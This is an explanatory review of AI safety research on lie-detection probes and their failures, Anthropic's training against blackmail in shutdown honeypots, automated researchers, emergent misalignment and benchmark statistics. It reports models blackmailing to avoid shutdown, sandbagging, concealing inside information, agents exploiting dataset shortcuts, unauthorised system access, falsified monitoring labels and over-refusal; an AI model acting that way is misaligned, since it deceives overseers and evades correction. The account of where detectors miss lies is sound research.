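A model can also mislead people without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some did this reliably. A probe for falsehood is not designed to detect such answers.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tried to detect the intention to deceive instead. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their training data. Each pair used the same text, such as "The blue whale is the...", but the model was instructed to pretend to be an honest person in one version and a deceptive person in the other. The researchers discarded the last five tokens of each fact, so the probe had to rely on the effect of the instruction rather than on whether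 the finished statement was true.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on richer scenarios. In one, a model playing a trading bot hides its use of inside information from its boss. In another, a model sandbags, or deliberately does badly on a test. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets such as these, which are very different from the simple facts used in training.

They also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this figure only by copying what appears to be an error in the published code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, but the probe classifies whole answers by their average token score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers in the role-playing dataset. The correction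 doesn't affect AUROC.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten datasets. They also trained 23 probes with more specific instructions, most of them for a particular kind of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The table gives AUROC for the probe trained with the original instructions and for the best specific probe on each dataset. The three MASK datasets come from a benchmark that tests whether models stay truthful under pressure to lie.

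| Dataset | Original instructions | Best specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game (false claims about itself) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The original method worked almost perfectly when someone had told the model outright to lie. It was barely better than guessing on sandbagging, although Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported success there on another model. On known facts, honest answers usually scored higher than lies.

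Natarajan and colleagues picked the best specific probes after seeing the test results, so the last column shows what perfect matching could achieve. A single probe chosen in advance averaged 0.721. They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and use a probe built for it. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that this often helps when the kind is known, but it offers little protection against a kind nobody expected.

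Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations for those nine therefore contained enough information to separate the labels, but a probe trained on one dataset often failed to separate them in another.

### Results by type of lie

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) contains lies that open models generated themselves, grouped by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. Cooney and colleagues report that in the original paper's tests, existing detectors had balanced accuracy close to chance in many settings.

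In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on a mixture of other examples and tested them on four of the benchmark's types, using a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table gives AUROC for linear probes at two depths in the network, and for a probe trained on half of the dataset it was tested on.

| Type of lie | Earlier layer | Later layer | Trained on the same type |
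|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something untrue about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to avoid helping with harm | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The average over all four types and both depths was 0.47, close to guessing, but the results differed by type. The probes did fairly well on the first type, but on the last they scored an honest answer higher than a lie about 86% of the time. Reversing the probe's output would make it a good detector for the last type, but knowing to reverse it requires labelled lies of that type. The last column uses activations from the end of a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive, so it isn't a strict upper limit for the same probe.

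One probe that Moustafa and colleagues tested was designed to fix the negation problem by separating the direction for truth from the direction for whether a sentence is negated. Earlier work had found that this improves transfer. The probe averaged 0.48 on the four types, almost the same as the ordinary probe, so fixing this known failure did not help with lies that differ in other ways. A probe that could also use products of pairs of activations did slightly worse, at 0.42.

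Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained the language model itself, rather than a probe, to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from open models in 12 settings, then trained on half of the lie types and tested on the rest. Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types it included, but AUROC on the others reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the untrained model. Combining more datasets for training didn't improve results on the lie types left out.

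Detectors transferred better between types of lies that looked alike. Those trained on one version of sycophancy worked reasonably well on others. Training a detector on cases where a model denied being able to handle ASCII text helped it detect cases where a model pretended to be bad at chess. But detectors trained on other types of lies could hardly detect sandbagging, and detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lies did.

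Larger models often did better without any special training. The largest, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked whether a transcript contained a lie, so there was too little room for improvement to show whether training would have helped.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

Most of the lies in these tests come from prompts that tell or pressure a model to lie. A developer would be more worried about a model that had learned during training to hide something. Cooney and colleagues at AISI compared the two cases.

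The experiments on prompted lies used 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Each model first answered trivia questions under a neutral prompt. It then answered the questions it had gotten right again, this time with one of 64 prompts that encouraged lying or one of 64 that encouraged honesty.

To study trained lies, researchers built 13 "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour. One of them treats the user as a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses feminine word endings, but when asked directly, it says it doesn't know the user's gender. The reasoning it writes before that answer shows that it has this information.

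The researchers tested a language model acting as a judge and three other detectors. The Apollo probe is the design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The new Did-You-Lie probe uses the model's activations from its yes-or-no reply when asked whether it just lied. For the third detector, the researchers follow an answer with 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and look for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's replies. They trained each detector separately for every model. The table shows medians.

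| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained lies, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance, although its AUROC was still 0.75. The probe tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary answers no longer separated the two. A developer with only the finished detector would have had no warning that the threshold had failed.

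The two probes also failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues reproduced the gender-hiding models' behaviour with a prompt instead of training. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was 0.50 even then, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie in either form. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training the model had caused the probe's drop in accuracy.

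The judge, which read the model's written reasoning as well as its answer, did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This comparison favours the judge because the researchers kept only cases in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

On prompted lies, every detector tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Nobody has shown that this trend holds for trained lies. All 13 model organisms come from two closely related Qwen models. Lies that emerge on their own in ordinary training might also differ from both kinds.

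### The difficulty of labelling deception

All these scores depend on the labels being right. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers do not yet have the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. It gives three reasons.

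A model may give a false answer out of learned habit, without trying to deceive anyone. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to fool its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably just learned to respond to the name. To tell the difference, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour depends on what the other party believes.

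The model may also be playing a role. In one MASK scenario, it is a secret service agent, and the president asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the president that everything was secure, but surrounded its answer with descriptions of its posture and expression, as if writing fiction. MASK would label the answer dishonest, though it isn't clear that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

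Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. Researchers often infer a belief in one context and assume that it persists in another. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, uses labels that count a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and answered wrongly on a statement that it otherwise gets right. But when Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. If the instructions had changed its belief, its answer was an honest mistake.

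Later checks support their concern. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to review the Liars' Bench cases in which a model chooses a wrong answer to avoid helping with harm. For one widely used model, the reviewer's answer differed from the one marked as correct in 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers. This may partly explain the weak result on that type in the Mistral experiment, where even a probe trained on the same type reached only 0.82. Hopkins and colleagues found that about a quarter of their labels changed when a stronger model reviewed them.

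Detectors trained on simple lies might generalise to strategic ones, but Smith and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm this without examples of strategic deception. Researchers would do better to test for lying in the sense of saying something false while believing otherwise, which is easier to establish because it requires evidence of the belief but not of a plan to deceive. A model's behaviour on other tasks can provide this evidence, as the French translation does. On held-out questions where gender mattered only indirectly, the two gender-hiding designs behaved as intended in 60% of cases on one base model and 78% on the other.

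Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of this reply. Showing that a model has a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection, so their test can include only lies that some method can expose. The reply still answers part of the objection, because detectors also failed on lies where the evidence of the model's belief was much better, so bad labels cannot fully explain poor transfer.

How much the labelling problem matters also depends on what the detector is used for. An auditor who uses a detector to choose which transcripts to read can judge it by whether those transcripts contain bad behaviour. Cooney and colleagues consider this use plausible, but they think current detectors are far from supporting high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, such as that, with at least 95% probability, the model does not believe it has a certain goal.

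### Where detectors did transfer

Several detectors worked well beyond their training examples when the new lies differed in only some respects. Early truth probes transferred across topics. The Apollo probe, trained on simple facts, had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84 (range 0.64 to 0.95) on the 31 models that lied under varied prompts, although it had to be retrained for each model.

*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies reached an AUROC of 1.0 in four other languages, even when the honest and deceptive prompts were matched in length. Within one family of models, a probe trained on lies elicited in one way scored 0.873 on average on lies elicited in another. Transfer between model families weakened when prompt lengths were matched, so some of its apparent success may have come from detecting length.

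The position of the lie also affects transfer. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found good transfer between short conversations that ended on a lie, but poor transfer to longer ones where the lie came earlier. Adding the same key phrase to the end of every conversation improved the results considerably. The Did-You-Lie probe also takes its activations from the reply to a fixed question, and it kept the highest balanced accuracy of the three non-judge detectors on trained lies. But a fixed ending is not enough by itself, since a probe that used a follow-up question about deception had an average AUROC of 0.41 across the four types of lie when Moustafa and colleagues tested it.

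## Does safety training in one setting improve behaviour in others?

Unlike a lie detector, safety training changes the model itself. Developers show the model examples of good behaviour, or reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, and then release it to the public. The training therefore has to carry over to situations it did not cover.

### Training Claude not to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic published a set of fictional scenarios in which models from across the industry sometimes took seriously harmful actions. In one, a model reads and answers email, with the overall goal of serving American interests. It learns from the messages that Kyle, an employee who is having an affair, is about to shut it down with his superiors' approval. The model can accept the shutdown, object openly, or threaten to reveal the affair. Some models, including Claude 4 models, blackmailed him. Anthropic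 calls this kind of failure agentic misalignment.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour away. The researchers tested models on three honeypots, which are scenarios that offer a model a tempting but unethical way to reach its goal. These involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of cases on average.

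The researchers first generated tens of thousands of new scenarios with the same structure as the tests. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave and trained Sonnet 4 on them. Although every example showed the right choice in a very similar situation, the model still misbehaved in 15% of the test cases.

The researchers then generated answers with an added instruction to think carefully about the role of AI, act openly and respect established rules. They removed this instruction before training the model on the answers. In these answers, the model again declined the bait, but it also discussed why. In one, where it could have falsified performance data, it explained that this would be dishonest, said the measure being used was unfair, and decided to object through the proper channels. Training on such answers reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

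In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the model. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight and asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful reply. The model uses no tools and has nothing to gain. The table compares the results for Sonnet 4.

| Training data | Amount | Harmful choices on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
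| Similar scenarios, bait declined | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, bait declined with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data therefore matched the largest set of test-like scenarios with about 1/28 as much text. The number of examples doesn't explain the gap between declining the bait and declining it with reasons, because the results were similar when the researchers cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

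Most of the benefit of the advice data came from the content of the answers, not the data's format. In the last preparation step, a model rewrote each answer to agree better with Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without that step, training on the advice data left misbehaviour at 19%, hardly better than no training. The advice data therefore differed from the test-like scenarios in both its setting and how the researchers prepared the answers. The comparison shows that data from a different setting can work very well, but not that the different setting caused the improvement.

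### The audits that training did not target

The two best datasets looked equally good on the honeypot scores. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covers a much wider range of misbehaviour and was not used to build either dataset. Training on the test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment on this audit, even though it had nearly eliminated harmful choices on the honeypots. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score, ahead of the untrained Sonnet 4 and the models trained on the smaller and larger sets of test-like scenarios.

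Training on something close to the test can therefore do harm, because it lowers the score that developers use to detect a problem while leaving most of the problem in place. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky for this reason, but they consider it sensible for a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one specific trick, where the test covers nearly everything the developer wants to fix.

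Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed a similar pattern. It had been trained on the test-like scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence about the cause.

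### From chat to tools

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the original failures. Anthropic's safety training might have encouraged the behaviour by accident, training for other skills might have caused it, or the safety training might have had a gap. They now favour the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, which had been enough for models used mostly for chat but not for models that act on their own.

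Researchers suggest that a model in a situation its safety training doesn't cover falls back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. Two experiments support this. Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the researchers changed the AI's name in one of the scenarios from Claude to something else. Training models on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described difficult conversations with users.

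Developers usually continue with reinforcement learning after this stage, which could erase the improvement. In a test on a smaller Claude model, the gains from the constitution documents lasted through a further round of reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks, but those tasks also rewarded good behaviour. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit loopholes if later training rewarded this.

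In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to simple chat tasks containing harmful requests. They left the requests unchanged, and the model never needed the tools. Adding these tasks to the training mix made honeypot scores improve faster. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it suggests that part of the gap between chat and agentic settings comes from superficial features such as the presence of a tool list.

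All these experiments used Claude models, and Anthropic ran both the training and the audits. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why several of the methods work and that other developers may get different results. They also cannot rule out harmful actions in situations the audits don't cover. Anthropic later described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, and acknowledged that it had not anticipated them in its pre-release audits. In July 2026 it published case studies showing that agentic misalignment persisted in the industry, with frontier models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels used for monitoring AI.

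### A training method that automated researchers found

Anthropic has also used AI agents to search for training methods. Agents can try far more methods than people can, which makes it easier to find one that works only on a particular dataset. Two studies from 2026 measured how well the winning methods worked in other settings.

The first concerns weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model provides the training labels for a stronger one. Researchers use it as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

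PGR = (P − P_weak) / (P_ceiling − P_weak).

P is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, P_weak is the weak model's own accuracy, and P_ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the strong model reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked with a weak model of half a billion parameters and a strong one of four billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work over five days.

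The researchers then tested two of the agents' methods on datasets the agents had not used in their search, one for checking mathematical answers and one for checking computer code. They could adjust numerical settings but not add or remove parts of a method. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still about double the human result on code. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics and worsened performance on code.

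The second method may have failed on code because it relies heavily on the strong model's own judgements before any training, and those judgements were much less accurate for code than for mathematics. Someone who knew both facts could have predicted the failure.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system raised the score by only half a point, which is within random variation. The published accounts differ on which method was used. Anthropic's summary says it was the most effective one (PGR 0.97), while the technical report by Wen and colleagues describes a different method with a PGR of 0.78. If the technical report is right, nobody has yet shown whether the most effective method works at that scale. The researchers attribute the poor result to weak signals from the untrained model, which the method needs to correct the labels. They tried only one way of questioning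 the model and suspect that a better one might have helped.

The agents also found shortcuts. In the mathematics dataset, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so one agent ignored the weak model and always chose that answer. For code, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same language model, and which of those groups contained more correct solutions. The researchers had prepared a second test set for each subject, with different or harder problems, and expected it to expose such shortcuts. The shortcuts worked there too, presumably because the researchers had built both test sets in a similar way. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing new methods on entirely different datasets.

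### Tuning on several benchmarks or on one

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), dealt directly with safety failures. It used teams of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to work on ten failures separately. Each method the agents proposed could train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents knew which benchmarks would determine their score but never saw the test items.

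For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, which they call the headroom closed:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the headroom. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, or separate parts of one benchmark, and a method's overall score was the geometric mean of its results. For three results of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is the cube root of their product, 0.43, while the ordinary average is 0.63. A single result of zero makes the whole score zero. A method therefore could not get a high overall score by doing very well on one benchmark and making little progress on the others.

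For each failure, the researchers also kept one test hidden from the agents. The table describes each hidden test and shows the best results on the benchmarks used for tuning, from the figures that Chen and colleagues published.

| Failure | Headroom closed in tuning | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | choices between reward and ethics in text adventures |
| Deception | 82% | a different benchmark with new incentives to deceive |
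| Prompt injection | 79% | attacks on a model that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks (tricks to get harmful answers) | 67% | a new type of trick and a new way of grading |
| Social bias | 60% | scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | a regulation left out of the tuning data |
| Power seeking | 41% | games left out of the tuning data |
| Hallucination | 40% | checking whether summaries are consistent with their source |
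| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | false premises and repeated pressure over several turns |

On all ten hidden tests, the method that had scored highest in tuning did better than the untrained model. The researchers did not adjust the finished models for these tests. The evidence is weaker for privacy and power seeking, where the hidden test was a separate part of a benchmark that the agents had also used for tuning. It is stronger for prompt injection, because the hidden test involved an agent using tools and the tuning benchmarks did not.

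For each failure, the researchers chose one of the leading methods based on the hidden tests and evaluated it in two more ways. First, an automated auditor using Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated new situations and talked with the trained model for one, three or five turns. Trained models behaved better than untrained ones in almost every combination of failure and conversation length. Second, the researchers used each method to train a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement on the hidden tests remained. Because the larger models were trained anew, this second result doesn't show that a finished model's improvement transfers.

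To test whether the result depended on tuning on several benchmarks, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with only one. A team working on prompt injection closed 70.9% of the headroom on its single benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed only 2.0% of the headroom on one and scored −11.9% on the other, where the model did worse than before training.

They ran a larger version of this experiment on jailbreaks, with three teams of eight agents. One team tuned on HarmBench, one on JailbreakBench and one on StrongREJECT, all using the same small model. The teams proposed 1,188 methods in total and trained 453 of them. For each team, the second column gives the median of its eight agents' best results.

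| Benchmark used for tuning | Headroom closed on it | Average change on three other scores |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% | within 0.03 of zero |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | within 0.03 of zero |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | within 0.03 of zero |

The average in the last column combines two scores for resistance to jailbreaks with one for how many harmless requests the model answered. One of the three scores rose and two fell, so at least one jailbreak score must have fallen. This differs from the pattern expected if the model had refused more of everything, which could have raised both jailbreak scores, lowered the third, and left the average near zero.

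Tuning on one benchmark also rewarded excessive refusal. The researchers rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the headroom and the accepted ones 28.6%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the researchers required at least 58%. Without this check, the method with the best safety score would often have made the model nearly useless.

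These experiments covered two of the ten failures, with one team for each benchmark, and no team tuned on two. They are good evidence for using more than one benchmark but don't show how many are enough. Using several helps partly because a trick that works on one seldom works on the rest.

Methods that scored higher in tuning did not always produce better behaviour in other settings. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7 on the auditor's scale, where lower is safer. A mid-ranked method reduced this to 2.5, and the top-ranked method did only slightly better, at 2.1. For deception, the top-ranked method did slightly worse than a mid-ranked one, though the difference was within random variation. Chen and colleagues looked at only four methods for each failure, so they treat the pattern as a question for further work.

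The researchers also note that benchmarks and automated audits only approximate behaviour in real use, and that they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. General abilities may also have declined. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The methods still passed the researchers' check because a test of 200 items cannot reliably detect a drop of that size.

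A final experiment used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on all ten failures at once. This closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent had tuned its method on the same kind of audit that produced these figures, so they are weak evidence of how the model would behave on other tests.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The effects of harmful training can spread much further than those of most safety training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time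 on eight questions they had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

In a control experiment, the researchers kept the vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code was nearly the same in both datasets, so the code alone could not explain the difference. The writer's intentions, as implied by the examples, appeared to matter.

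The leading explanation for why training on harmful examples in one subject changes a model's behaviour in others involves personas. A language model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of writer. According to this explanation, training on harmful examples strengthens internal features that represent malicious or reckless characters. Because the model uses the same features in every subject, its behaviour changes in all of them.

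Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found evidence for persona features in four open models. Harmful training strengthened features linked to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas, and weakened others linked to safety and the assistant's identity. Artificially strengthening a single feature in a normal model made up to 62% of its answers misaligned. Adjusting features in a misaligned model brought it nearly back to normal. These interventions show that the features can control the behaviour, but training may also change it in other ways.

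### What the persona explanation predicted

Nadaf compared the persona explanation with a simpler one. Training on bad advice changes many of a model's weights, and some of those weights may happen to affect other behaviour. Bad behaviour would then spread as a side effect of training, without a representation of character causing it. Nadaf tested where the two explanations' predictions differ, using one open model with 14 billion parameters.

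If the persona explanation is right, the relevant structure should already exist before any harmful training. Nadaf tested this by giving the unmodified model the same text twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the text was identical, differences in the model's activations reflected the described speaker. For each of four subjects, including code, Nadaf summarised these differences as four directions in activation space. The prediction held, with directions for different subjects having an average overlap of 0.51, on a scale where 1 means identical and random directions would score about 0.0008.

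Removing the structure should also prevent the spread. If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular directions of length 1, then

h′ = h − VVᵀh

removes from the activations h everything that lies along those directions. Nadaf applied this operation throughout harmful training, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. In the opposite experiment, adding the persona directions to a model that had received no harmful training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

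The removal experiment is not decisive, because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. The removal may have stopped the model from learning from that data at all. To isolate the spread, an intervention would have to let the model learn the narrow behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice, without changing its other answers.

A third prediction was that, if a model treats bad examples as evidence about the kind of character it should imitate, bad examples from several subjects should be stronger evidence than the same number from one. Nadaf divided a fixed amount of harmful data among four subjects and found that broad misalignment increased, even after allowing for the effects of variety alone and of combining separately trained changes.

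Nadaf found that a model's original training objective was about seven times as sensitive to movement along the persona directions as along random ones. This contradicts the strongest form of the persona explanation, which implies that a model can move along the persona directions with almost no effect on that objective. Such freedom of movement would explain why the model's character changes so easily.

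The other failure concerns the control experiment that had made the explanation attractive. When Nadaf repeated it, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases, and models trained on the educational version did so in 4.5% to 8.0%. The educational framing should have made the models safer, but if anything it made them less safe. A more sensitive measurement found a small difference in the expected direction at the first step of training, but ordinary chat data pushed the model towards misaligned answers more strongly than insecure code did.

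The evidence for the persona explanation is therefore mixed for this model. The shared structure exists and can produce misalignment, but the role of implied intentions is less clear than the original experiment suggested. One independent researcher conducted the study on a single model, so other groups need to repeat it.

Some researchers reject the idea of personas altogether. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that the idea treats language models too much like people, and that the properties of the training data should explain how misalignment spreads. On this view, the more similar the original model represents a question as being to the training examples, the more harmful training affects its answer. Consistent with this account, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment spreads unevenly, and they could predict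 which questions would be affected from the model's activations before the harmful training began. But a defender of personas could accept the same result, because some questions may evoke a particular persona more than others.

If narrow training can change a model's general character, training on good examples should also improve its behaviour more widely. Kutasov and colleagues relied on this idea when they trained Claude on documents about its constitution. They hoped that a detailed picture of Claude's character would let training on a few of its traits bring out the rest, and the results were encouraging. But the persona explanation doesn't easily account for the results from their first dataset. Thousands of examples of a model declining to blackmail or sabotage anyone barely changed its behaviour, while 6,000 examples of insecure code changed another model's answers on unrelated subjects.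 One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that the first model already behaved well most of the time, so more good examples added little new information.

### Forecasting how far a behaviour will spread

Developers could prepare for these effects without settling the cause if they could forecast their size. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, or to flatter users excessively. They then measured how often the behaviour appeared in that subject and in others. Across many training settings, the two rates approximately followed

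Φ⁻¹(p_other) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained).

Here p_trained is the rate in the subject used for training and p_other is the rate in another subject. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Suppose the training subject is medicine, α is −0.5 and β is 0.5. If a model gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions, the formula predicts 31% for the other subject. If the medical rate rises to 84%, the prediction rises to 50%. With a smaller β, the predicted rate in the other subject rises less for the same rise in the medical rate.

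The researchers tested the formula by fitting it to four models and predicting the fifth. The median R², the share of the variation the predictions accounted for, was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice. These are good results for a social or behavioural measure, but the exceptions were large. After training on unsafe advice about extreme sports, four of the models had a β between 0.39 and 0.66 for medical questions, while the fifth had 0.16. The usual line would have overestimated how quickly the behaviour spread in that model.

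The formula also needs separate values of α and β for each pair of subjects, so it cannot predict behaviour on a subject that nobody has tested. For example, predicting how a new model will behave on medical and household questions requires earlier measurements of other models on both.

Common ways of limiting what a model learns, such as restricting the size of the changes to its weights, hardly altered β. They reduced the spread mostly by weakening the behaviour in the original subject too. Changing which layers could learn had a larger effect. At the same level of learning, unsafe advice spread less when training altered only the last three layers than when it altered only the first three (for medical and household questions, β was 0.37 and 0.63 respectively). Flattery spread to other subjects almost completely in either case. Mukherjee and colleagues studied only undesirable behaviour,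 so we don't yet know whether training the early layers would help good behaviour spread further.

Other remedies can give a false impression of success. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments in which Dubiński and colleagues tried three: mixing harmless examples into the training data, training on harmless data afterwards, and using a prompt during training that asked for the bad behaviour, so that the model would connect the behaviour with the prompt. All three made emergent misalignment disappear from general tests, but the models still gave misaligned answers when a question resembled the harmful training data. The Claude model trained on test-like scenarios had the opposite problem. It behaved well on questions like its training data but kept its faults elsewhere. To catch both problems, a developer has to test the model on questions close to its training data and far from it.

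## Why does a result on one benchmark predict so little about the next?

Suppose a training method raises a model's safety score by 20 points on one benchmark. On another benchmark for the same failure, the gain could easily be 5 points or 35, even if nobody made a mistake on either. Statisticians describe this by splitting the gain measured on benchmark b into three parts:

d_b = μ + u_b + e_b.

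The mean μ is the method's true effect averaged over all benchmarks for that failure. The deviation u_b is how far its true effect on benchmark b lies above or below μ. The sampling error e_b arises because researchers test a limited number of items. The standard deviation of u_b is the between-benchmark spread. The standard error that papers usually report is the standard deviation of e_b alone.

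### A gain of 20 points

If the standard error is 1.5 points, the usual 95% interval is 20 ± 1.96 × 1.5, or about 17 to 23. This interval is for the true effect on the benchmark that the researchers used. For a new benchmark they have to allow for two deviations, because the method may have suited the old benchmark unusually well and may suit the new one unusually badly. With a between-benchmark spread of 10 points, the interval becomes

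20 ± 1.96 × √(10² + 10² + 1.5²),

or about −8 to 48.

Testing more items on the same benchmark barely helps, because even an unlimited number would remove only the 1.5² term and narrow the interval from 55.7 points to 55.4. Testing on k benchmarks instead of one divides both the 1.5² term and one of the 10² terms by k. With ten benchmarks and a mean gain of 20, the interval is about −1 to 41. The other 10² term stays the same however many benchmarks the researchers use, because it comes from the next benchmark's own deviation.

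These calculations assume that the researchers know the spread, but they cannot learn it from a single benchmark. They could measure a gain of 20 points whether the method gains 20 points everywhere or gains nothing on average and happens to suit this benchmark. They can estimate the spread only from differences among several benchmarks, and the estimate is poor when there are few. The last column of the table accounts for this uncertainty by using Student's t distribution, assuming that the estimated spread is 10.

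| Benchmarks tested | Interval for a new one, spread known | Interval for a new one, spread estimated |
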